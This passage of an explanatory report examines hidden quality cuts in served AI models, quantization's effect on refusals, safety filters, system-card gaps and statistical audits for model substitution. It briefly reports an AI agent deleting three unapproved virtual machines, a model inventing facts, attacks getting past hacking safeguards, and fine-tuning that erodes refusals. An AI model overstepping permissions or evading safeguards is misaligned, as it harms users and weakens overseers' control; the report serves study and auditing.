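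Whether Anthropic also wanted to save computing power is disputed. It had suffered outages and tightened usage limits at peak hours, and Nolan reports widespread speculation that it was short of chips. Some of that speculation came from competitors. OpenAI's revenue chief wrote in a memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough capacity. Anthropic told Axios that the change had nothing to do with a shortage. Lower effort shortens the wait, makes a subscriber's allowance last longer and cuts the provider's costs, so one cannot tell from the change alone which of these mattered most.

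Anthropic chose to delete old reasoning to reduce processing, but a bug made the deletion harmful. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model has access to its reasons for earlier edits. After an hour without activity, the stored copy of the conversation expires and the servers have to process the whole text again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays Cherny's example of a session with 900,000 tokens, where reprocessing would use up a significant part of a subscriber's limit. Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, when the user came back, but the program deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning.

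Some commenters quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut its costs and used speed as an excuse. That could be true of the single deletion it had planned, but the repeated deletions probably cost the company money because they interfered with caching. Anthropic believes this interference is why some customers hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

The brevity instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, and the 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. The instruction was in force for four days in April, so it can't explain anything users noticed in March.

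Willison (2026) concluded from the postmortem that the complaints reflected real problems, though the models themselves were not to blame. Some claims remain unresolved. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who reported that brevity instructions were still in place after Anthropic said it had removed them. Other users said that Claude Code hands work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than customers expect, and that this is visible only in detailed logs. The postmortem doesn't discuss this.

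### The AMD director's logs

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. The average number of times Claude read code before each edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, which cites The Register. An automatic check for behaviour such as stopping too early or asking for unnecessary permission had never gone off before 8 March, but then did so about ten times a day for the rest of the month. Laurenzo concluded that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering.

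Counts of logged actions are better evidence than impressions, and with this many sessions, the change is unlikely to be due to chance. But the logs come from one demanding working environment, and Laurenzo didn't rerun the same tasks on an older version. Different work, or the new model released in February, could explain part of the change. Fewer reads also don't necessarily mean lower quality, although Laurenzo saw more mistakes and had to intervene more often.

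Laurenzo's figures on reasoning are weaker evidence. The analysis estimated that the depth of Claude's reasoning had fallen about 67% by late February. Cherny replied that Claude Code had begun hiding the reasoning that month but had not reduced it, so the saved files didn't include it. This objection doesn't apply to the counts of code reads. If the 67% decline was real, it happened before 4 March, so none of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem can have caused it.

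A possible cause is adaptive thinking, which lets the model adjust how much it reasons on each turn. Anthropic made it the default on 9 February. After reading five transcripts from another dissatisfied user, Cherny confirmed that every request had run at high effort. Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One user said this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes, so its account of the spring is probably incomplete.

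### Disputes over OpenAI's models in 2026

On 15 May 2026 OpenAI's status page reported an investigation into GPT-5.5 "performing worse for some users". The company applied a remedy about eight hours later and closed the incident on 17 May, according to Pingoru's copy of the entry, *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). The entry shows that OpenAI took the complaints seriously, but it does not give the cause or size of the problem.

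Some declines in ChatGPT's quality had a documented cause that users could easily miss. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a limit of 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours for Plus subscribers, after which ChatGPT switched to a "mini" model. Vaughan says that OpenAI's help pages explained the switch but that the interface gave no notice and kept the old label. If so, a subscriber who reached the limit in the middle of a task would have seen a sudden drop in quality with no explanation on screen.

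In July 2026, users accused OpenAI of lowering the reasoning effort of the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one user who said that Sol's values for "juice", OpenAI's internal name for the reasoning budget, had fallen severely since release and were lower than those of two cheaper models. Tibo replied for OpenAI that there had been "no nerfing", but also said that the company had changed reasoning efforts in experiments to find out why customers were using up their allowances so quickly, and had since reversed the change.

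This social media post is the closest any developer has come to admitting an undisclosed cut in reasoning. OpenAI appears to have published nothing about it on its own site, and no major news outlet seems to have covered it. The post omits how far the company lowered the effort, for how many customers and for how long, and nobody has published a measurement of the effect on the answers.

Release day may also be a misleading baseline. thezvi reports that Sol ran one reasoning level above the setting users had chosen for its first few days. If so, anyone comparing later service with those days would have seen a decline when OpenAI corrected the mistake, even though customers were then getting the level they had selected. Benchmark scores from those first days would also be too high.

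The evidence behind the September 2026 complaints about GPT-6 Astra is weaker. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) ("OpenAI starts fixing GPT-6 Astra's drop in intelligence"), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技, reported that users first praised the model but began complaining within days of its release. Users writing in Chinese seemed worst affected, and many believed that OpenAI was routing them to a low-end model. The site suspected a shortage of computing power. It also reported that an update to the ChatGPT and Codex app on 15 September had helped some users without fully solving the problem.

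Despite the headline, 快科技 quotes no statement from OpenAI, and neither the company nor an established news outlet appears to have confirmed the routing. The site recommends a web page that tries to identify the model from patterns in the random numbers it generates, but gives no error rate for the test. Similar fingerprint tests have raised many false alarms when a service adds its own instructions to a prompt. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so some of these users probably used resellers, which could have substituted a weaker model themselves.

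### How well each explanation fits

Bugs are the best-supported explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted faults that made answers worse, and users had described several of the symptoms before engineers found the causes. Many of these bugs came from attempts to make the service faster or cheaper. Anthropic chose the approximate ranking of tokens because it was faster, a performance optimisation produced the stray Thai characters, and deleting old reasoning was meant to save processing. The companies didn't intend to reduce quality, but they took some risk of doing so to gain efficiency.

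Product defaults also explain some of the complaints about quality, and customers can test for them by raising the setting and repeating the task. But defaults can't explain all the complaints from the spring of 2026. Nolan reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, said on X that Claude Code was "extremely sloppy" even at maximum effort. The history bug, which didn't depend on the effort setting, might have caused this.

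Fading novelty could plausibly explain complaints, but its effect hasn't been measured. Axios mentions the theory that users get used to a model that once seemed magical and start to notice its flaws. If so, people would complain a few weeks after every release, whether or not anything had changed, and 快科技 says that they do complain every time. A developer could test this by showing users old and new answers to the same prompts without saying which were which. The theory can't explain a change in logged behaviour such as Laurenzo's. It is also risky for a company to rely on, because in both 2025 and 2026 Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and many of them turned out to be right.

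Users may also be giving the models harder work. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of routine tasks and 50% of hard ones. If hard tasks rise from a fifth of someone's work to half, the success rate falls from 82% to 70% with no change in the model. The Codex investigation partly supports this explanation, since customers' setups had become more complex. But Tibo also found that session length had stayed fairly steady, so the effect may have been modest.

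Random variation causes some complaints. If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks and a person gives it 20 a week, there is about a 3% chance that it will fail at eight or more of them. Among a million such users, around 32,000 would have a week that bad even if the service didn't change, and they are the most likely to post about it, so the number of angry posts is a poor measure of quality. Random variation doesn't explain a sharp rise in complaints on a particular date, and such a rise is more useful evidence if the date matches a known change.

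No public evidence proves that a major developer has secretly served a smaller or more heavily quantized model to save money. The confirmed deliberate changes affected how much the model reasons, remembers and writes. They were mostly made to subscription products, where the provider gains most from using fewer tokens. This is consistent with trying to save money, but also with the companies' explanation that users wanted faster answers and usage allowances that lasted longer.

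The denials deserve some weight, because many employees would have to keep quiet about a secret substitution. But they cover less than they seem to. In 2025, Anthropic denied making cuts because of demand, time of day or server load, which doesn't rule out a permanent change that applies to everyone. The document containing its 2026 denial also describes a default that Anthropic had knowingly set lower. When OpenAI said "no nerfing", it also admitted that it had been experimenting with customers' reasoning effort.

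## What cheaper serving does to safety behaviour

Most of the complaints about Claude Code and ChatGPT came from people whose own work had suffered. A cheaper setup can also change how a model handles dangerous requests or what it does with access to someone's files. Buyers are much less likely to complain about some of these changes.

| Behaviour | Example of a failure | Usual victim | Would the buyer notice? |
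|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | The model helps someone write malware | People attacked with it | Seldom, since the person who asked is satisfied |
| Answering harmless requests | A nurse asks about overdoses and gets a refusal | The user | At once |
| Honesty | The model reports a check it never did | The user, and anyone who relies on the result | Only by checking |
| Following restrictions | A bank's chatbot gives advice the bank has forbidden | The bank and its customers | If someone complains or reads the logs |
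| Staying within limits as an agent | The model deletes files nobody asked it to delete | The user, sometimes others | Usually, once something is missing |

The best models also fail in these ways. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), an employee gave GPT-5.6 Sol permission to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. The question here is whether cheaper serving makes such failures more common.

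The argument for concern is that providers approve a cheaper setup because its quality scores hold up, but safety behaviour can change even when those scores don't. Most users never send a request that would reveal the change, and when the change does cause harm, the victim is often not a customer. Few customers therefore leave, and the provider has little reason to look for the problem.

The first step is plausible but poorly documented. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, writes that quantized models often go through quality tests first and safety tests later, if at all. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, writes that people usually check only capability. Neither author surveyed providers. There is much more evidence for the second step, nearly all of it about quantization and refusals.

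### Refusals lost while quality scores held

Kadadekar tested six open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The study compared each original with versions rounded to about 2 to 8 bits per weight in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. It also included eleven 4-bit versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to limit the damage from rounding. Kadadekar ran the same quality and safety tests on all versions. The safety tests included harmful requests, truthfulness and bias.

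Kadadekar classed a compressed version as a "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10. Nine of the 45 versions met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it. Seven of the nine were compressed with AWQ or GPTQ.

| Model | 4-bit method | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
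| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |

The other two were GGUF versions at about 2 and 3 bits. No GGUF version at 4 bits or more was a hidden danger. Kadadekar also looked for a general link by pairing each quality measure with each safety measure. In all 36 pairings, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others, so no single quality threshold would have worked for every model.

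The quality scores in this study are less reliable than the refusal counts. They measure how coherent an answer is and how closely it resembles a reference text. A small Llama model scored 8 points higher after its weights were rounded, but rounding is unlikely to have improved it that much, so the rise probably reflects a change of style. A provider that ran hard mathematics or programming tests might have noticed damage and rejected some of these versions. The refusal counts were originally labelled by an AI model. When a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, it agreed on 89.9% of them, and all ten of the worst cases remained.

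In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found safety losses in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They varied how the software picks tokens and recorded how often each model complied with harmful requests. Under the setting where compliance rose most, Llama complied with 25.1% of requests at 16 bits, 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits with AWQ. Gemma's rate rose from 10.4% at 16 bits to nearly 18% at both 8 and 4 bits. Llama's score on a general chat test fell only slightly, from 6.65 to 6.51 out of 10.

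They also tried three methods that retrain the model as part of quantization. With ordinary sampling, the original Llama had complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. After 4-bit quantization with a few harmless examples as training data, it complied with 17% to 42%, depending on the method. With a few harmful examples, the range was 71% to 85%. Retraining can erode refusals by itself, so rounding is probably not the main cause of these losses. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 2 7B, without quantizing it, on instructions of which 5% were malicious, and its rate of harmful answers rose to 40%.

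Other researchers have found almost no effect. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, put 313 forbidden requests to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The share of harmful answers never changed by more than 3 percentage points. For Qwen3 8B it was 6.7% at 16 bits and 5.4% at 4 bits, while refusals rose from 75% to 79%. Inside some 4-bit models, the researchers did see signs of a greater readiness to comply with dangerous requests. This readiness didn't show up in their tests of the models' answers, but they warn that it could matter under a cleverer attack.

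### Is it more than random noise?

Any change to a model's weights will alter some of its answers, so Kaya first measured how much refusals vary when the model has barely changed. In three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, 8-bit quantization changed whether the model refused on 3% to 10% of harmful prompts. About as many switched from refusal to compliance as the other way, and the overall refusal rate didn't change significantly. A single harmful request that the original refuses and the compressed version answers is therefore very weak evidence that compression made the model less safe.

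At 4 bits, two of the three models did shift, in opposite directions. In one test, Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant reply and let the model continue. Qwen 2.5 3B produced harmful content for 18.0% of requests at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to an AI judge. By Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19 points, with a wide margin of error. In the other test, the prompts disguised harmful requests in ways that real users have tried. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the same style also rose, by 5.7 points, so it had become more cautious rather than better at recognising harm. Qwen3 4B showed no significant shift in either test.

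The main experiment tested whether any error of the same size would have had these effects. Kaya built six more versions of each affected model, replacing the rounding errors that quantization adds to the weights with random errors of the same size, some made by shuffling the real ones. On average, the random errors raised Qwen's compliance by 0.4 points and lowered Llama's by 1.1, while the real errors raised Qwen's by 6.2 and lowered Llama's by 10.3. In individual random versions of Llama, compliance moved by up to 7 points in either direction.

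Kaya then scaled the real errors, testing W + aE for several values of a. Doubling the errors enlarged both shifts. Reversing their sign (a = −1) moved each model slightly the other way, though each reversal could be due to chance. At half strength (a = 0.5), Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, but a standard measure of how well it predicts text had hardly changed, so a provider relying on that measure would have missed the shift.

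4-bit quantization affected these two models more than random noise did, but its effect depended on the exact rounding errors, which differ between quantization software. A common 4-bit GGUF format shifted neither model. These differences help explain why published results conflict. In Kadadekar's tests, Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by more than 20 points with either AWQ or GPTQ. In Kaya's, AWQ had no significant effect on the same model, and GPTQ made it comply slightly less. The two studies used different prompts and software, so they may both be right, and a buyer can learn little about safety from a label such as "4-bit AWQ".

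All the models in these experiments are small, mostly between 1 and 9 billion weights. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models of 13 or 70 billion weights, or to frontier systems, without repeating the tests. Larger models may tolerate rounding better, and their developers have more means to find and repair damage. These studies are therefore not evidence either way about whether a very large open-weight model sold at 4 bits is safe.

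### Smaller models, less reasoning and weaker filters

None of the quantization studies tested how substituting a distilled model affects safety. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models offer a partial comparison. In a test of the most dangerous biology requests, OpenAI judged 94.3% of answers safe for Sol, the flagship, 95.0% for the cheaper Terra and 94.6% for Luna, the cheapest. Terra and Luna also resisted malicious instructions hidden in search results and tool outputs about as well as Sol did. They were weaker where safety depends on ability, making more factual errors and doing worse at complex tasks that required them to avoid overwriting a user's work.

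OpenAI trained all three models for safety, but a host that distilled its own substitute from ordinary questions and answers might get a model that rarely refuses, because its training data contained few refusals. OpenAI says that when its voice models pass work to another model, the result reflects the safety training of the model that does the work. The same should be true of any router.

Lower reasoning effort could improve or weaken safety. Automated monitors that read a model's reasoning catch misbehaviour more reliably when there is more reasoning to read, so a provider that cuts reasoning also weakens this check. But OpenAI found that Sol overstepped its instructions more often than GPT-5.5 in programming work, and suspects that Sol's persistence at the highest effort levels is part of the reason. OpenAI ran the safety tests for its August update, described in its *GPT-5.6* card (2026),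 at the lowest effort available, because most usage is at that level. This is sensible, but the card doesn't compare refusals across effort levels, so readers can't use it to judge the effect of a cut.

Much of a service's protection comes from filters outside the model. At OpenAI, a fast program picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or hacking. It passes suspicious ones to a second model, which compares them with the company's policy and can block the answer. Sol and Terra, but not Luna, also have a newer filter that reads the model's internal activity and can pause an answer as the model writes it. OpenAI says it matches the safeguards to what each model can do.

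An attack that OpenAI found in its own testing shows how much the filters contribute. With blocking switched off, the attack could get Sol to complete 83% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark. With the filters on, this fell to 10%, and then to zero after OpenAI strengthened them. Other attacks still worked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got past the hacking safeguards in every round of its testing.

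A host that runs an open-weight model gets the refusal behaviour trained into the weights, but must supply its own filters. Any provider could save some computing power by running its filters on fewer conversations. Its quality scores would stay the same, or rise because filters also block some legitimate requests. OpenAI's tests show what such a cut could do, but not whether any provider has made one.

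### Who would notice

The third step of the argument holds up well for harmful content. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI had the model write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. At that rate, someone who gets 100 replies a month has a 0.9% chance of seeing at least one such reply that month. If a cheaper setup doubled the rate, the chance would be 1.7%, and some of the people affected would have asked for the content.

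Users notice unnecessary refusals because they block something the user wants, so a cheaper setup that makes the model too cautious draws complaints. Customers are less likely to complain if the setup makes the model too compliant, which may even please some of them. People who want help with something harmful have reason to seek out the most lenient provider, and they won't report the fault.

Whether the harm falls on others depends on the behaviour. The victims of malware have no contract with the provider whose model helped to write it. But someone who loses files through an agent's mistake is a customer, or works for one, and will probably complain. A company whose chatbot breaks its restrictions has its own reputation to protect, and may test the model before using it. A person in distress who gets dangerous advice about self-harm is both the user and the victim, but may be unable to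 complain.

The resulting pressure can be weak. Under the reputation condition, the provider with a $20 margin and a $30 saving on every $100 of sales is deterred only if the monthly chance of discovery multiplied by the share of business lost is at least 1.5%. If a loss of safety had a 1% chance per month of becoming public and the provider would then lose a tenth of its business, the product would be 0.1%, far too low to deter the cut.

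However, a provider can stay safe without giving up the whole saving if it keeps the cheaper setup and pays for safety tests and repairs. If these cost $1,000 a month, a provider with monthly sales of $1 million spends 10 cents per $100 of sales. By the same formula, that is worthwhile even if the product is as low as 0.005%, so weak pressure is enough. For a host with monthly sales of $10,000, the same work costs $10 per $100, and the product would have to be 0.5%. The argument about weak market feedback is therefore most convincing for small hosts, and for harm to people who aren't their customers. A large developer also has to consider lawsuits, regulators and its own staff.

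### The version tested and the version served

Developers publish safety reports, often called system cards, when they release a model. The model that customers use may differ from the one in the report. *Scope of testing*, a page from a copy of OpenAI's card for its earlier model o1, lists two tested versions, one "near-final", and notes that results for the model in production "may vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters and the hidden instructions. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi objected that the card's tests were largely not of the o1 that OpenAI released.

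Some of this gap is hard to avoid, because outside experts need weeks with a model before its release, while the developer is still improving it. For GPT-5.6, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of Sol. OpenAI also warns that its comparison scores for older models, which it takes from recent snapshots, may differ slightly from the ones it published before.

One name can also cover two versions at the same time. On 6 August 2026, ChatGPT switched to new versions of Sol and Luna, while Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions. OpenAI tested the August versions separately. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the new Sol's replies broke the company's rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI saw no such increase in trials with real users and said it would investigate the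 difference. GPT-5.5 Instant's rate had fallen from 16.1% at release to 3.3% in June without a change of name, so the figure in its original card was out of date and too high.

OpenAI often publishes new results when it updates a model. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a card for the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna and another for an update to Luna on 29 October. But changing the serving software or the default effort level doesn't create a new model version, so a developer could make either change without issuing a new card.

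The gap between the model that was tested and the one that customers use is usually wider for open-weight models. The developer tests the original weights, someone else may quantize them, and a host then adds its own instructions and filters, or none. Unless the host repeats the safety tests, nobody has tested that combination.

### How a cheaper service can stay safe

Providers can reply that they test safety before making changes, and OpenAI's repeated cards show that at least one large developer does so for model updates. The number of replies a test needs depends on the method. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the harassment rate in ordinary conversations, from 8.6 to 17.2 per 100,000, a provider needs about 270,000 replies from each version. With conversations chosen to be difficult, about 220 from each version would be enough to detect a difference as large as 3.3% versus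 9.9%. Even a small host could run this smaller test, although it would learn only about the kinds of request it had included.

Kadadekar proposes a first check that takes even fewer resources, based on how a model words its refusals. Versions that had come to refuse less often also tended to open their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A score based on such signs identified all ten of the worst versions and put 23 of the 45 in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar tuned the score on those same versions, so it may work less well on others.

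Quantization can also be made to preserve safety. Chen and colleagues' repair method gives the original and quantized models the same prompts, then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's answers. It changes only the weights that matter most for safety. This cut one 4-bit Llama model's compliance with harmful requests from 42.3% to 2.4% and took 1.2 hours of chip time. A second version needs no retraining but keeps the important weights at 16 bits, which gives up part of the saving. At the paper's default of protecting 60% of the weights, the average would be 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight.

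Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, build safety into the quantization step. Their method adjusts the quantized model to resemble the finished model, and to differ from the version before safety training where those two models disagree most. They tested it with both the weights and the data passing through the model at 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding weights alone. On a test of knowledge about safety, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6% at 16 bits, 57.5% with the best standard method and 60.1% with theirs. For Qwen2 7B, the gain over the best standard method was only 0.3 points. The extra work took about four minutes on a 7-billion-weight model. The test doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

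Quantization can even make a model safer. Tan and colleagues used an 8-bit quantization step to repair models whose refusals had weakened in later training. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 37% to 8%, and accuracy on the models' main task dropped by less than a point. Cheaper serving therefore doesn't have to weaken refusals, at least in models of this size, though these results don't show how many hosts use such methods.

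Routing can also serve safety. A provider can send a conversation about suicide to a slower model that handles such subjects with more care, which costs more than treating it like any other chat. For dangerous technical questions, the provider may use a weaker model instead. When Sol's safeguards block a request, OpenAI lets the user try again on a less capable model, and Anthropic often sends flagged queries to weaker models. A weaker model can give an attacker less help even if it refuses no more often. But a biologist whose harmless question triggers the filter also gets a worse answer, and unless the provider discloses the switch, can't tell whether it was made for safety or to save money.

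## Statistical tests of which model is answering

A buyer who suspects a quality cut can compare an endpoint's answers with answers from a trusted source, such as a copy of the published weights, the developer's own service, or a record of what the same endpoint returned last month. Because models pick tokens randomly, even two sets of answers from the same model will differ. The buyer can use a statistical test to check whether the two sets differ more than two sets from the same output distribution would by chance.

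A statistical test can flag an honest provider, which is a false positive, or miss a real change. Its power is the probability that it detects a real change. An auditor usually fixes the false-positive rate in advance, often at 5%, and then tries to maximize power with few paid requests. Both rates affect how likely a flagged endpoint is to be running an altered model. If 10 of 100 endpoints run altered models, a test with 77% power and a 5% false-positive rate will flag about eight of them and four or five of the 90 honest endpoints, so more than a third of the flags will be false.

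### Asking the model, or judging its style

Asking a model what it is reveals at best its family and developer, which a cheaper version shares. A hidden instruction can change even that answer. When Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models identified themselves correctly much less often. The instruction sometimes failed, as when a model replied that it came from Mistral AI and not from Meta. A wrong name doesn't prove substitution either, since an honest host may have given the right model a different persona.

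A model's writing style is more informative. Earlier researchers trained classifiers to recognise it, and these told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. But Cai and colleagues' classifiers did no better than guessing at which answers came from copies quantized to 8 bits.

Looking for identical answers at temperature zero doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts and two small models, and the services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. An auditor therefore has to compare whole sets of answers and allow for some difference between them.

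### Maximum mean discrepancy

The 2024 audit of Llama hosts by Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, which is a rule for scoring how similar two answers are. Theirs counts the positions at which the answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

The statistic combines three averages of this score:

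MMD = average k between two reference answers + average k between two endpoint answers − 2 × average k between a reference answer and an endpoint answer

The test compares only answers to the same prompt, then averages over prompts. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is close to zero. If the endpoint runs something else, answers from the same source tend to match each other better than they match answers from the other source, and the MMD is positive.

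Suppose every answer consists of three tokens, each of them A or B. The reference copy answers AAB and AAB, and the endpoint answers ABB and ABB. The two reference answers match at all three positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. A reference answer and an endpoint answer match only at the first and last positions. Therefore

MMD = 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2

To find out whether an MMD of 2 is large, the auditor pools all four answers and splits them at random into two groups of two. If the source of an answer makes no difference, every split is equally likely. Two of the six possible splits keep the AABs together and the ABBs together, and give an MMD of 2. The other four put one AAB and one ABB in each group, and give 2 + 2 − 2 × 2.5 = −1. The p-value is the share of splits with an MMD at least as large as the observed one, here 2/6 or 33%, so this result could easily be chance.

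With four answers on each side, there are 70 ways to split the eight answers into two equal groups. The same complete separation would then have a p-value of 2/70, or about 3%, and the endpoint would fail at the 5% level. Real audits have too many possible splits to list, so the software tries a random selection, for example 1,000. If a reference copy is cheap to run, the auditor can instead compare it with itself many times to see how large the statistic gets by chance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin mostly did this in their simulations because shuffling the answers can reduce the test's power.

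The kernel compares answers one position at a time, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. If one model answers AA or BB with equal probability, and another answers AB or BA with equal probability, both produce the same mix of As and Bs at each position. Their MMD is zero although they never give the same answer. A stricter kernel could count only identical answers, but long answers are hardly ever identical, so the test would need many more samples. In practice, quantization and retraining usually change which tokens appear at each position, which the original kernel can detect.

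### What the test detects and misses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin measured the test's power by comparing original models with altered versions, including quantized ones. With 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer, the median power was 77.4% at a 5% false-positive rate, but power varied widely between models.

| Model | Power against 4-bit version | Power against 8-bit version |
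|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% |

The test flags the 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B barely more often than if it flagged 5% of endpoints at random. This is tolerable because 8-bit weights rarely reduce quality much. The 12% detection rate for 4-bit Gemma is more worrying. An auditor can conclude little from a pass without knowing the test's power for that particular model.

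Replacing the whole model is easier to detect. The test's power was 100% for every pair of models the researchers tried except pairs within the Llama family. For the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, it was 75%. A smaller model from the same family is also the substitute a host would find most convenient. Collecting more answers per prompt increases power, and the researchers estimated that using 50 instead of ten would still have kept each of their audits under $5.

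The test also reacts strongly to a wrong temperature, so an endpoint can fail with exactly the right weights.

The test is much weaker when the host substitutes only some of the answers. If a share s of the answers comes from the substitute, the expected MMD is multiplied by s². Suppose the endpoint in the toy example answers ABB one time in five and AAB otherwise. The expected MMD is then 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 instead of 2. When Cai and colleagues mixed 8-bit answers into those of large Llama models, the test's power fell to about 5% when the 8-bit share fell to a fifth, so it flagged the altered service no more often than an unaltered one. A host that did this would save only about 9% of its costs, since each 8-bit answer costs about 45% less, but this test would be unlikely to detect it.

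### Ranking each answer against a reference copy

A newer test uses more information from the reference copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, sends each of 100 prompts to the endpoint once and generates 100 answers to each prompt with the auditor's own copy. The test then scores every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the copy's probabilities. Each token has a rank, which is 1 for the most likely token, 2 for the next, and so on, and the score summarises these ranks on a logarithmic scale.

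The auditor then finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If it scores higher than 83 of them, its position is 0.83. For an honest endpoint, the positions from all the prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the endpoint runs a quantized model that picks unlikely tokens slightly too often, they will bunch towards 1. The test measures any unevenness with

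ω² = 1 ÷ (12n) + Σ [(2i − 1) ÷ (2n) − rᵢ]²

where n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest position. With 100 prompts, a perfectly even spread would be 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on, which makes the sum zero. The further the real positions are from these values, the larger ω² becomes and the smaller the p-value.

The researchers compared this rank-based test with MMD, allowing each 100 answers from the endpoint. They varied the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged each test's power across those shares. For 4-bit versions, the rank-based test averaged 39% against MMD's 21% for Gemma 2 9B, 59% against 50% for Mistral 7B, and 64% against 63% for a small Llama. For 8-bit versions, neither test averaged more than 16%. The rank-based test is clearly better for some models, but neither test reliably detects small changes.

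The rank-based test is also less sensitive to formatting than MMD. MMD flagged one company's Mistral endpoint in every trial. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position and prevented matches. After the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged the endpoint 21% of the time, about as often as the rank-based test did with or without the space.

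Each audit needs at most 3,000 output tokens from the endpoint, because the answers stop at 30 tokens, but the auditor also has to generate 10,000 answers with their own copy of the model. The prompts come from real conversations, since a provider may treat requests differently if it recognises them as tests.

### Fingerprints of known models

For private models, an auditor can record answers from the developer's own service and use them as the reference. LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) does this for many models at once. Miao and colleagues describe it as using eight handwritten prompts that draw distinctive answers from different models. A classifier trained on the recorded answers then finds the model that most closely matches the suspect endpoint.

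LLMmap's eight prompts cost almost nothing, but the method has a narrower use than MMD. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) points out that LLMmap's designers wanted it to ignore minor changes to a model. That helps it recognise a model in different settings but makes it a poor choice for finding quantization. One of the models on LLMmap's list will also always be the closest match, even if the endpoint runs a model that isn't on the list. A match with a small, cheap model is therefore weak evidence unless the match is close.

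In October 2026, Miao and colleagues published a test for resellers that uses even simpler questions. Five prompts, two in Chinese and three in English, ask the model to choose from a fixed set of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often. The auditor asks each question 1,000 times at a trusted endpoint and stores the tallies. For each audit, the auditor then asks the reseller every question 50 times, which takes 250 requests in all.

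Suppose the official model picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, and the reseller's version picks it in 15 of 50. If they were the same model, we would estimate that it picks 7 58.6% of the time (615 ÷ 1,050), so the reseller's version should have picked it about 29 times. A chi-squared test squares the gap between each actual and expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. Here, the test gives a p-value of about 0.00003.

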